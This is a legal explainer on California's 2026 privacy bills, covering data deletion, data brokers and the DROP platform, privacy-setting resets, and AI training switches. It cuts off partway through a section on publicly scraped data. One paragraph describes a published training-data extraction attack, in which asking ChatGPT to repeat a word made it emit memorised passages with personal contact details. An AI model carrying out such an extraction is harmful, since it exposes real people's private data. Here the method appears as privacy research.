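# California's 2026 privacy bills and what they mean for AI and automated use of personal data

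## California's privacy law and the 2026 legislative session

California regulates companies' use of personal data through one general statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), and narrower laws on data brokers, wiretapping, employment and children's online services. In the legislative session that ended on August 31, 2026, lawmakers passed bills in all of these areas. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until September 30 to act on them, signed most but vetoed a ban on selling the most sensitive kinds of data.

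Few of the bills specifically address artificial intelligence, but they affect it because companies train AI systems on personal data and use those systems to rank people, set prices for them or supervise them. General rules about which data a company may keep, share or collect from its staff also apply to data used in AI systems.

### Whom the CCPA covers

*SB 923 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, begins with the fundamental right to privacy established by the state constitution. The CCPA turns that broad right into specific duties for companies. The legislature passed it in 2018, and voters amended and re-enacted it in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act.

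Proposition 24, a ballot measure, lets the legislature amend the CCPA by an ordinary majority, but only in ways that further the measure's purposes. Bills that amend the CCPA therefore include a declaration that they further those purposes. SB 923 includes one, according to the bill text in the state legislation database of CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom.

"Consumer" is a slightly misleading word here. It means any California resident, whether or not that person has bought anything, and so it includes employees, job applicants and children. "Business" is narrower than it sounds. It means a for-profit company that does business in California, decides how and why to use consumers' personal information, and meets at least one of these tests:

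- its gross annual revenue exceeds $26.625 million;
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year;
- it earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The revenue threshold was originally $25 million. A 2024 law, AB 3286, made the state's privacy agency responsible for adjusting it regularly, according to the *California Privacy and AI Legislation Tracker* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The next adjustment is due in January 2027. The definition excludes government bodies and most nonprofits. It may also exclude a young AI company with little revenue that gathers data about millions of people from the open web, because the second test counts buying, selling and sharing data but not collecting it.

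Personal information is any information that identifies a consumer or household, relates to them, or could reasonably be linked with them. The definition has some exclusions, most importantly publicly available information. Sensitive personal information is a protected category of personal information that includes a person's location to within 1,850 feet, health and genetic data, biometric data used for identification, immigration status, the contents of private messages, and account passwords. The California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) added neural data, meaning measurements of activity in a person's nervous system.

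### What consumers can demand

The CCPA gives consumers the right to request that a business disclose, delete, or correct the personal information it has collected about them. Under the statute's text as CalMatters reproduces it, the business must respond free of charge within 45 days. It can take another 45 days when reasonably necessary, if it notifies the consumer during the first period. It may verify the consumer's identity, but it may not require them to open an account to make a request.

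Under the CCPA's right to know, a business must disclose the data it collected "directly or indirectly", including data it bought. Until SB 923, the right to delete covered only data the business had collected from the consumer. A person could therefore discover that a company held a purchased profile of them but have no right under the CCPA to have it deleted.

Consumers also have two rights over data that a business keeps. They can tell the business not to sell or share their personal information, and they can limit its use of sensitive information to what an average customer would reasonably expect the product or service to need, plus certain other permitted purposes. A business needs consent before it sells or shares the personal information of a consumer under 16, and a parent must give that consent if the child is under 13. A business may not retaliate against people for using any of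 these rights.

Under the CCPA, a business sells personal information when it passes it to a third party for money or anything else of value. A retailer that trades its customer list for market research has sold the list. "Sharing" has a special meaning in the law: passing personal information to a third party for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites and services, whether or not anyone pays. For example, a shop's website shares data when it reports a visit to an advertising network so that the visitor will see ads for the same shoes on other sites. Passing data to a contractor that processes it only on the business's behalf, under a contract with the required limits, is ordinarily neither selling nor sharing.

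Under those definitions, a company that gives customer records to an outside AI developer in return for a discount, and lets the developer build its own products with them, has probably sold the records, so its customers can opt out. If the company instead trains its own model on the same records, the right to opt out of sale does not apply because the company has not passed them to anyone else. The CCPA still requires that use to be proportionate to the purpose for which the records were collected.

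Opting out site by site is tedious. AB 566 addresses this by requiring browsers to support a signal that communicates the user's choice to every site they visit. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists it among the bills Newsom signed in 2025. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as most of the 2026 laws.

### CalPrivacy and the Attorney General

The California Privacy Protection Agency, created by Proposition 24, is one of two public bodies that enforce the CCPA. It now goes by CalPrivacy and appears in bill texts as the CPPA. The agency writes the detailed regulations under the CCPA, including those on automated decisionmaking, and it can investigate businesses and fine them through its own administrative process. According to the digest of AB 883 at CalMatters (2026), it also registers data brokers, which are businesses that sell information about people with whom they have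 no direct relationship, and maintains the state's deletion mechanism, which lets people send a single deletion request to all of them.

CalPrivacy also seeks changes to the law it enforces. It sponsored SB 923, formally backing the bill and arguing for it in the legislature. When the bill passed, CalPrivacy applauded the vote in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). According to *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026), the agency told the Senate Committee on Appropriations that it expected only minor near-term costs from the bill.

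The Attorney General enforces the CCPA by suing for civil penalties. The Attorney General and CalPrivacy cannot both penalize a business for the same violation, and CalPrivacy must pause its case if the Attorney General asks. Individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches, which is one reason lawyers for website users have turned to the state's much older wiretap law, the subject of SB 690.

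### How a bill became law in 2026

California's legislature has two houses, the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate. A bill's prefix, AB or SB, shows which house it started in. Sessions last two years, and 2026 was the second year of one. Alajaji (2026) notes in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, a review for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that several bills continued from 2025. AB 883, AB 1331, SB 690 and SB 354 all date from that year. Any bill that had not passed by August 31, 2026 died, and its supporters would have to start over in the 2027–2028 session.

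SB 923 took a fairly ordinary path to becoming law, which is recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB923* (2026). Senator Josh Becker introduced it on January 28, and the Senate's privacy committee approved it in April. The appropriations committee then placed it on the "suspense file", a holding list for bills that cost the state money, and released it in May. The full Senate passed it 31–0 on May 27. In the Assembly, the bill also went through a privacy committee and a suspense file, and an amended version passed 49–14 on August 26. The Senate had to vote on the amendments, and it accepted them the next day without opposition. The bill reached the governor on September 2. He approved it on September 27, and the Secretary of State filed it that day as Chapter 482 of the year's statutes. This filing, called "chaptering", officially marks that a bill has become law.

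Some bills changed subject during the session. The earlier versions of AB 2246 at CalMatters (2026) show that it began as a nonsubstantive edit to a rule on cannabis manufacturing, became a request for a report on children's safety features on social media, and ended as a full replacement for the state's children's design code. Descriptions of a bill from the spring can therefore be badly wrong about the law that came out in September.

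Newsom had 30 days after the session ended to sign or veto the bills before him. Any bill he did not act on would have become law without his signature, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) counts 1,160 bills, and Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026) reports that he approved 1,040 and vetoed 120, or about one in ten. He acted on children's online safety early, on September 10, and left the workplace bills until the last day.

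A new California statute normally takes effect on the following January 1. Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026) traces this default to the state constitution and finds nothing in those three bills that changes it. A bill can set a later date for its duties, as SB 947 does, or take effect immediately, like SB 1000, a law on labelling AI-generated content.

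### The bills and their outcomes

| Bill | Subject | Outcome | Governor's action (2026) | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 923 | Deletion of data obtained from third parties | Signed | September 27 | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 883 | Data brokers and the state deletion platform | Signed | September 27 | January 1, 2027 (default) |
| AB 2561 | Privacy settings in operating systems and apps | Signed | By September 30 | January 1, 2027 |
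| AB 1542 | Ban on selling or sharing sensitive personal information | Vetoed | September 27 | None |
| SB 690 | Private lawsuits over website tracking | Signed | September 30 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 947 | Automated decisions about employees | Signed | September 30 | July 1, 2027 |
| AB 1883 | Workplace surveillance tools | Signed | September 30 | January 1, 2027 (default) |
| AB 1331 | Workplace surveillance | Signed | September 30 | January 1, 2027 (default) |
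| SB 354 | Personal data in insurance | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AB 2564 | Personal data and prices | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AB 2246 | Children's data and online design | Signed | September 10 | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1709 | Addictive features for users under 16 | Signed | September 10 | January 1, 2027 (default) |

"Default" marks bills for which the date rests on the general rule alone; their texts may start particular duties later.

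Official records document most of the outcomes. The governor's office listed AB 883 in *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (2026), and AB 1331, AB 1883 and SB 947 in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The legislative record at CalMatters (2026) shows that SB 690 was chaptered on September 30. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's post updated after the deadline, marks AB 2561 as signed but doesn't give the day. The same post confirms the veto of AB 1542, but the veto date comes from a commercial bill tracker, GovBuddy's *AB 1542* (2026).

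The status of SB 354 and AB 2564 is less clear. Neither appears in Frankfurt Kurnit's post or among the passed bills in Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Both law firms list only a selection of bills, so the absence does not show that these two failed. Bill numbers are also worth checking, since WilmerHale's post prints AB 2246 as "AB 226".

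California has no official "privacy package", and counts of the bills vary by source. Wiley lists 19 AI bills and seven privacy bills. Frankfurt Kurnit lists the same seven under privacy but only four under AI and chatbots, with two more on digital replicas and synthetic performers in a separate group. The lists differ partly because Wiley includes bills on health care, auditing and legal practice that Frankfurt Kurnit leaves out. The rest of the difference comes from how the bills are classified. Wiley puts AB 1331 and AB 1883 under AI, though both restrict how employers monitor workers and could as easily count as privacy laws. It also puts AB 2 under AI, though that bill covers social media platforms' liability for injuries to children. Counts made in early September also include bills that Newsom later vetoed.

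The law each bill changes determines who must comply with it. SB 690 amends the wiretap law, SB 947 the Labor Code, and AB 883 the separate statute on data brokers. AB 2561 adds a new chapter to the Business and Professions Code. AB 2246 uses the CCPA's definitions but does not amend it. Of the ten bills with a confirmed outcome, only AB 1542 and SB 923 were written to amend the CCPA itself. The governor vetoed AB 1542, so only SB 923 changed it.

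## SB 923 and AB 883: deleting personal data that came from third parties

Companies often hold data about their customers that the customers never gave them. A shop can buy an estimate of a household's income, or a prediction of its interests, from a data broker and attach it to the household's order history. SB 923 will let customers make the shop delete the purchased data along with the rest. AB 883 will require brokers to check the state's deletion platform more often. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but some of AB 883 does not start until July 1, according to *State Quick Hits* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable.

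### The new wording of the right to delete

The right to delete previously covered personal information that a business had collected "from the consumer". SB 923's main change is to extend it to information collected "from or about the consumer", according to the enacted text at CalMatters. The bill opens with findings about the gap in the old wording, and they describe a right that applies "regardless of source". The findings create no duties, but a court can use them to interpret the provisions that do.

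The amended section keeps the existing deletion procedure and extends it to purchased data. A business that receives a request it can verify must delete the data from its own records and tell its contractors to delete their copies. It must also notify every third party to which it sold or shared the data, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The section does not require the business to pass the request back to the broker that supplied the data, so a customer who wants the broker's copy deleted has to use the state platform, DROP.

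Because the section sets no cut-off by date of collection, a request made in January 2027 covers records the business bought years earlier. The section also does not reopen old requests, so a person who asked for deletion in 2026 will probably have to ask again to have a purchased profile deleted.

SB 923 also changes how people make requests. Most businesses must offer at least two methods, including a toll-free number. Until now, a business that operates only online and deals directly with its customers has only had to offer an email address. From January it must also provide an online method, "such as a web form or online portal". Sourcepoint, which sells privacy-compliance software, considers this the least interesting part of the bill but the most likely to take engineering time.

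### The suppression record

If a company that buys data in bulk erases every trace of a consumer, it cannot recognise that consumer in the broker's next monthly file and will add the profile again. SB 923 therefore lets a business that obtained data from someone other than the consumer keep a record of the deletion request and "the minimum data necessary" to make sure the information stays deleted. Privacy lawyers call this a suppression record or suppression list. The business may not use the retained data for anything else.

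The minimum data the retailer needs to keep depends on how the broker's incoming files identify people. If the files use email addresses, the retailer needs to keep the email address, or a scrambled version of it, but has no evident need for a birth date or purchase history. If the files use postal addresses, it needs to keep the postal address.

Sourcepoint points out that SB 923 does not set how often a business must screen incoming data or how long it must keep the suppression record. Each business will have to decide both and document its choices. Screening a file before loading it is safer, because a company that loads it first will hold the deleted data again until it checks.

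### What a business may still refuse to delete

SB 923 leaves the CCPA's eight exceptions to deletion unchanged. A business may keep personal information when it reasonably needs it to:

- complete a transaction, honour a warranty or recall, perform a contract, or provide something the consumer requested or would expect from an ongoing relationship;
- help ensure security and integrity, as far as the use is proportionate;
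- find and repair errors in existing functions;
- exercise free speech or another legal right, or protect another consumer's free speech;
- comply with the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act;
- carry out public or peer-reviewed research that deletion would seriously impair, if the consumer gave informed consent;
- make purely internal uses of the data that fit the consumer's expectations and the context in which the consumer provided it;
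- comply with a legal obligation.

A company that runs analytics or AI systems on its customer records may not be able to use the exception for internal uses to keep data it bought from a broker. That exception looks the most useful to such a company, but it depends on the context in which "the consumer provided the information", and the consumer did not provide the purchased data. The security exception fits purchased data better. A shop that buys information to detect stolen cards or fake accounts has a good case for keeping it, and the bill's findings mention resisting fraud.

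A larger gap comes from the CCPA's exclusion of publicly available information. Among other things, the exclusion covers information that a consumer disclosed to someone else without restricting the audience, if that other person then makes it available. According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this part of the exclusion lets businesses keep whatever they scrape from the internet. Senator Wahab's SB 435, which would remove that part, was also before the committee on the day it heard SB 923. Neither Venable nor Frankfurt Kurnit includes SB 435 among its selected bills that reached the governor.

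### An example: a retailer's customer file

Suppose an online retailer holds a customer's orders and delivery address. A broker sold the retailer an estimate that her household earns $90,000 a year and a score predicting that she is interested in camping. The retailer also calculated its own score for how likely she is to buy again. She asks the retailer to delete her data.

| Item | Source | Request made in 2026 | Request made from January 1, 2027 | What the retailer may keep |
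|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and address | The customer | Delete | Delete | Records it needs for open orders, warranties, recalls or tax |
| Income estimate | Broker | May keep | Delete | Normally nothing |
| Camping score | Broker | May keep | Delete | Normally nothing |
| Repeat-purchase score | The retailer's own calculation | Disputable | Probably delete | Possibly the score, for an expected internal use |
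| Record of the request | Created by the retailer | May keep | May keep | The request and the minimum data needed to recognise her |

If she makes the request on January 11, 2027, the retailer has until February 25 to act, or until April 11 if it needs the one permitted extension and tells her in time. When the broker's next file includes her income estimate, the retailer checks the file against its suppression record and discards her entry.

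The deletion also affects automated systems that use the file. In his statement to the committee, Senator Becker described retailers that buy demographic data and purchasing histories to build profiles for "marketing and pricing decisions". Once the retailer has deleted the income estimate, its software can no longer look it up when choosing which advertisement or discount to show her. The next section, which discusses AB 2561, covers whether the retailer must also change a model it has already trained on her record.

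### Scores the retailer works out itself

SB 923 does not mention inferences, so whether it covers the repeat-purchase score depends on its general wording.

The score is almost certainly personal information. When CalPrivacy (2026) fined the data broker LocateSmarter in August, it objected, among other things, to the company's handling of data that sometimes included guesses about whether a person was "litigious". It described inferences as a protected form of personal information. The score is also clearly "about" the customer, and the legislature said it aimed to create a right covering all personal information about the consumer, whatever its source. It would be strange if the retailer had to delete a score it bought but could keep an identical one it calculated from the same facts.

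A retailer could reply that the right still applies only to information a business has "collected", such as an order or a purchased file, and not to a score it calculates. The provision on suppression records concerns data "obtained" from a source other than the consumer, and that word also describes a purchase better than a calculation. The arguments legislators heard for the bill were also about third-party data, not a company's own analysis.

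The first reading is stronger because the second would leave a profile in place after a request to delete everything, which is the outcome to be prevented according to the findings. But the text is ambiguous. A retailer also has a better claim to the internal-use exception for its own score than for a purchased one. For example, a shop that suggests ink to a current account holder who bought a printer there is doing roughly what that person expects.

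The Delete Act, which regulates data brokers, leaves less room for this argument because it requires brokers to delete "any personal information related to that consumer," however they got it. JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* accordingly lists conclusions about a person's income, hobbies and political beliefs among the data that a request can remove.

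### How other states treat purchased data

California lagged behind other states on deleting data that came from third parties, despite its reputation for having the country's strictest privacy law. Virginia's law, which many states copied, already covers data "provided by or obtained about the consumer". Sourcepoint finds that 20 of the 24 comprehensive state privacy laws it counts let a company keep a suppression record for data it got from third parties.

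Sixteen of those 20 also offer a second option, which lets the company keep the purchased data if it opts the consumer out of further processing, except for purposes that the law exempts. In the example, the retailer would still hold the income estimate but could not use it for marketing. SB 923 does not offer this option. Under Sourcepoint's classification, California joins Delaware, Maryland and Indiana, where the suppression record is the only route. New Jersey's second option is outright deletion. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) lists New Jersey with those three as states whose standard California now matches.

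A company that designed its deletion process to meet Virginia's definition already finds and removes purchased data, but a company that chose the opt-out in other states will have to build a way to delete that data for Californians.

### The dispute over SB 923

CalPrivacy told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the old right could mislead people into believing a company had deleted all their data when it had kept the data it bought, which hackers could still steal. The agency also noted that the Delete Act already required data brokers to delete data they had collected indirectly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made similar arguments. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, added that deleting everything about a person should be easier than sorting records by source.

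Twelve business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Bankers Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it to include the opt-out that 16 other states allow. The committee's staff replied that Proposition 24 gave Californians separate rights to delete data and to stop its sale or sharing, and that letting a company offer the second right in place of the first would weaken the measure. Since amendments must further the measure's purposes, this was a legal objection as well as a policy one. All 16 states also accept the suppression record, so a company that wants one process can use California's method in every one of them, which weakens the business groups' argument for consistency.

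The groups also objected to the rule on email addresses. Criminals harvest published addresses and send them phishing messages, which AI now helps them write convincingly and in bulk. The groups asked to be allowed to offer a web form instead of an address. The committee's staff answered that the bill already added a web form, and that making it optional would let companies keep using only email. This answer addressed the proposed amendment but left the security problem unresolved. The enacted law still requires online-only businesses to provide an email address, even when they have a secure form.

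### The Delete Act and how DROP works

SB 923 helps only people who know which companies hold their data, and people rarely know which data brokers have it. The legislature addressed this problem in 2023 with SB 362, the Delete Act, also by Senator Becker. The act required CalPrivacy to build the state's deletion mechanism, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP).

A shop does not become a data broker by selling its own customer list, because it deals with those customers directly. The legal definition also excludes companies to the extent that federal credit reporting and financial privacy laws, or the state's insurance privacy law, already cover them.

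Brokers must register each January. The 2026 fee is $6,000, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*. They must also disclose what they collect and who receives it, including whether they sold or shared data with developers of generative AI systems in the past year. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that a false answer costs a broker $200 for each day it stays in the registry, even if the mistake was honest.

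A request goes through DROP in these steps:

1. The consumer confirms that they live in California through the California Identity Gateway, a state service. DROP does not keep the information used for this check.
2. The consumer creates a profile with identifying details such as an email address or phone number, and chooses how many to give.
3. The consumer submits the request. It goes to all registered brokers, except any that the consumer chooses to leave out.
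4. DROP stores the details as hashes. A hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters that is hard to turn back. The same text always produces the same string, so two parties can find matching entries without showing each other the originals.
5. Each broker downloads the lists for the kinds of identifier it already holds. A broker with email addresses but no phone numbers takes only the email list, as CalPrivacy's *DROP Update* (2026) explains.
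6. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matches. The format matters because even a stray capital letter changes the hash.
7. If it finds a match, the broker deletes all the personal information related to that person, apart from exempt data, and directs its contractors to do the same. If it cannot verify the request, it must treat it as an opt-out from sale and sharing.
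8. The broker reports the result for each request, and the consumer can check the status in DROP.

*Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, from the consumer advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, notes that a broker that reacquires the person's information after deleting it must delete it again in the next cycle. The broker also may not sell or share new information about that person. The eight CCPA exceptions also apply to brokers, but a broker that relies on an exemption must report the denial to CalPrivacy and name the provision. From January 1, 2028, an independent auditor must check each broker's compliance every three years.

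Californians could submit requests from January 1, 2026, but brokers did not have to process them until August 1. Since then, brokers have had to check DROP at least once every 45 days. A request that arrives just after a broker checks DROP can wait 45 days for the next check, and the broker then has 45 days to process it. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* likewise warns that a status update can take up to 90 days.

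### What AB 883 changes for brokers

AB 883 shortens the 45-day periods for brokers to 30 days. A broker must open DROP at least every 30 days, process each request within 30 days of receiving it, and repeat its deletions every 30 days. The longest wait for a deletion therefore falls from about 90 days to about 60. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026) still introduces these duties with "Beginning August 1, 2026", a date left over from the Delete Act, but the shorter periods cannot bind brokers before the amendment takes effect on January 1, 2027.

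The Consumer Data Industry Association, which opposed the bill, argued that the legislature had originally chosen 45 days to match the CCPA. From January, a broker has 30 days to delete a profile, while a retailer that bought the same profile has 45 days under the CCPA and can take 45 more.

The rest of AB 883 is about elected officials and judges. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026) explains why. In June 2025, a gunman shot two Minnesota legislators and their spouses in their homes, killing Representative Melissa Hortman and her husband. According to court documents, the suspect had used online people-search services to find addresses, and police found the names of 11 data brokers in his car. The California Highway Patrol received reports of at least 310 threats against judicial officers from 2020 to 2025.

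From July 1, 2027, public bodies must tell elected officials and judges that they can use DROP. The Secretary of State notifies state elected officials, local filing officers notify local ones, the Judicial Council notifies judges, and the State Bar notifies State Bar Court judges. CalPrivacy writes the information included in these notices. Officials and judges still have to submit the requests themselves.

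The enacted version of AB 883 has no 10-day deadline for deleting officials' data, though several descriptions of the bill include one and Frankfurt Kurnit still reports it in its updated post. The deadline comes from an earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)*, a Senate committee analysis. Under that version, public bodies would have compiled lists of officials with their personal details, CalPrivacy would have loaded the lists into DROP, and brokers would have had 10 days to delete the data. By June 17 the Senate had replaced this plan with the notices. The final text directs brokers to handle officials' requests under the ordinary DROP rules, which means within 30 days.

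Officials and judges do get extra enforcement. If a broker fails to delete their data, the Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue on their behalf for a court order, actual damages and attorney's fees. The court can add punitive damages if the broker broke the law willfully. This enforcement also starts on July 1, 2027.

The June version of AB 883 would have let officials sue data brokers themselves. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, predicted frivolous lawsuits and exorbitant damages. The Consumer Data Industry Association argued that a small class of people didn't need a private remedy when CalPrivacy already enforced the Delete Act. Under the final text, only public lawyers can sue. According to LegiScan's *CA AB883* (2026), the Senate amended the bill only once after the June hearing, on August 21, so that amendment removed the private lawsuits.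 The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 71–2.

AB 883 may protect home addresses less than intended. The Delete Act uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes information lawfully made available from government records. A broker that took a judge's address from a property record could therefore argue that it does not have to delete the address. Other California laws restrict agencies from posting officials' addresses online, but they do not remove copies that brokers already hold.

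### Sign-ups, registered brokers and fines

DROP had 242,000 sign-ups in its first eight weeks, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026), and more than 300,000 by June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported that the total had passed 500,000 by August 25. That is still only a little more than 1% of Californians.

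The number of registered brokers has risen too. PPC Land gives 459 in spring 2025, more than 540 that December and 575 in February 2026. CalPrivacy now puts it at over 600. Some of the increase may come from companies that were already selling data and had not registered, since CalPrivacy has made those companies its main target:

| Broker | Announced | Fine | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROR Partners | December 2025 | $56,600 | Failure to register |
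| S&P Global | January 2026 | $62,600 | Failure to register, through an administrative error |
| LocateSmarter | August 2026 | $116,490 | Late registration; demanding partial Social Security numbers for opt-outs |
| SalesIntel Research | September 2026 | $36,400 | Late registration |

Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live*, a law firm's review, covers the first two cases, and CalPrivacy (2026) announced the SalesIntel fine. Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments* adds a third company penalized in August and September, Cybba. ROR Partners is a marketing firm that built consumer profiles from billions of data points, and S&P Global is best known for financial data, so the definition of a broker covers companies that would not call themselves brokers.

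SB 923 falls under the CCPA, where fines on ordinary businesses have been larger. CalPrivacy announced the latest in November, a $1.55 million fine on Hertz (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026).

The broker fines in the table all involve registration, and none is for failing to carry out DROP requests. The penalty for that is much heavier because the $200 daily fine applies to each request. A broker that left 1,000 requests unprocessed for 30 days could owe $6 million.

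## AB 2561 and personal data used to train AI

Starting January 1, 2027, AB 2561 prohibits an app or operating system from undoing a privacy setting that its user has chosen unless the user consents. Lawmakers did not write the bill specifically for AI, but it can also protect a user's choice in the large chatbots' setting that controls whether the company may train on their conversations.

### Settings that reset themselves

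Assemblymember Avelino Valencia introduced AB 2561 to deal with software updates that change people's settings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2561 (Valencia)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, gives an example from 2023. After installing Apple's iOS 17, some iPhone users noticed that two features they had turned off were on again. These were Significant Locations, whose data stays on the phone, and iPhone Analytics, which sends Apple details of how people use their devices. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, called such resets "privacy-slamming".

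The bill defines a "privacy setting" as any option in an application's privacy menu, or a similarly labelled menu, that lets a user control how the application collects, uses, shares, discloses, retains or processes their personal information. Sourcepoint points out that this includes controls that no privacy law required the company to offer, such as a switch for personalised content. A company can choose not to offer such a control, but if it does and a customer uses it, the company cannot quietly reverse the customer's choice.

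The definition fits apps better than operating systems. It refers to an application's menu, while the two iPhone settings belong to the operating system, so Apple could argue that the definition doesn't cover them. That argument is weak, because the April text defined "application" roughly as a software program that handles personal information, and an operating system is also such a program.

The menu's label may matter too. In late 2025, Anthropic kept the training switch for its chatbot Claude under "Privacy", OpenAI kept ChatGPT's under "Data controls", and Google kept Gemini's under "Activity". A court would probably treat "Data controls" as similar to "Privacy", but it is less certain to treat "Activity" that way.

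A company may undo a setting without consent in order to comply with state or federal law, a court order or a subpoena. It may also close a service or stop offering a privacy option, as long as the change maintains or increases existing protections. The August 20 amendment added these exceptions. The April text had none, and LegiScan's *CA AB2561* (2026) records no other amendment since then.

"Consent" has the same meaning as in the CCPA. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count. Nor does agreement that a company gets through a "dark pattern", an interface that steers people into a choice they did not mean to make.

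### The default rule that lawmakers dropped

As introduced in February, AB 2561 would also have required apps and operating systems to start with their most protective settings. TechNet (2026) led a coalition letter against the bill, which the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA also opposed. Opponents questioned whether a "most privacy protective" setting was feasible and how it would affect companies' operations. Valencia agreed in April to drop the requirement, and the registered opposition ended. On August 26 the Senate passed the final version 40–0 and the Assembly accepted it 79–0.

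The dropped requirement would have affected AI training more than any other part of the bill. The Consumer Federation of California supported the bill because companies were adding AI tools to email, search and social media and "automatically opting consumers in". The California Assembly's *AB 2561 (Valencia)* (2026), an analysis of the amended bill, still includes this argument in its favour. But the amended bill does not stop a company from turning on a new tool for everyone, because no user has yet chosen a setting for it.

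In September 2024, American LinkedIn members found a new setting, on by default, that let the company train generative AI on their data. From January, AB 2561 will prevent LinkedIn from turning the setting back on for members who have turned it off, though it would not have prevented the company from having it on by default.

### Applying AB 2561 to a chatbot's training switch

ChatGPT's switch is called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI has it on by default for personal accounts, while it does not train on business customers' data by default. AB 2561 would apply to changes in a switch like this as follows:

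| What the company does | Result under AB 2561 |
|---|---|
| An update turns the switch back on for someone who had turned it off | Prohibited without consent |
| New accounts start with the switch on | Allowed |
| The default changes from off to on for existing users who never touched the switch | Probably allowed |
| The company removes the switch and stops training on chats | Allowed |
| The company removes the switch and trains on everyone's chats | Prohibited for those who had turned it off, without their consent |
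| The company asks users to turn the switch back on | Allowed |

The third row follows from the bill's wording, which protects a user's "affirmative configuration". A user who sees that a switch is off and leaves it off has probably not configured anything.

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train its models on consumers' chats. It then asked existing users whether to allow it, using a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on. AB 2561 would probably not have applied, because those users had been relying on the company's policy and not on a setting they had chosen. If a company showed the same pop-up in 2027 to people who had turned training off, it would have to argue that pressing "Accept" was an unambiguous choice to turn training on.

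AB 2561 does not limit how often a company may ask people for permission to train AI on their data. The CCPA makes a business wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out of the sale or sharing of their data to opt back in. That wait does not apply when a company trains its own model on chats, because it is not selling or sharing them.

AB 2561 also fits poorly when a company leaves a user's training switch off but trains on the chats anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an audit of California web traffic in which 55% of the sites investigated set advertising cookies after users had opted out. Those sites ignored the users' choice without resetting it. Laws against deceptive business practices fit that conduct better.

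Sourcepoint notes that AB 2561 has no penalty or enforcement mechanism. Because it forms a separate chapter of the Business and Professions Code, CalPrivacy cannot enforce it. The most likely route to enforcement is the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General and some local prosecutors can sue over unlawful business practices and seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, which would be hard to show in a dispute over a reset switch. The separate chapter also means the CCPA's size thresholds do not apply, so a small chatbot start-up must comply with AB 2561 even if it is exempt from the CCPA.

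Turning off a training setting affects only future training. Anthropic said in 2025 that if users later opted out, it would stop using their chats to train new models but would not change models already trained on them. Whether the law gives people any claim over data in an existing model depends mainly on an earlier amendment to the CCPA.

### AB 1008: personal information inside an AI system

AB 1008, which Newsom signed in 2024, clarified that personal information can exist in paper documents, ordinary digital files and "abstract digital formats". These abstract formats include compressed files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The amendment took effect on January 1, 2025.

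Lawmakers had a reason to spell this out, because a language model does not keep its training text in readable form. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that such a model therefore stores no personal data, only fragments of words and the relationships between them.

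But models do memorise some passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced passages from its training data, some containing real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. Under AB 1008, a Californian's contact details inside such a model can still be personal information, even if they are stored only as numerical weights.

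The amendment does not define "capable", so it is unclear whether the word covers a model that reveals a phone number only after an expert attack, or just one that reveals it when asked. A company might also add a filter that blocks the number before the user sees it. The word "systems" helps such a company, because the filter is part of the system even though the model still holds the number. But the filter blocks the number without deleting it, so the system could still be said to contain personal information.

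### Text scraped from the public web

AB 1008 applies only to personal information, and the CCPA excludes publicly available information from that term. This matters a great deal for language models, because much of their training text comes from public web pages. The exclusion covers:

- information lawfully made available from government records;
- information that a business reasonably believes the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public;
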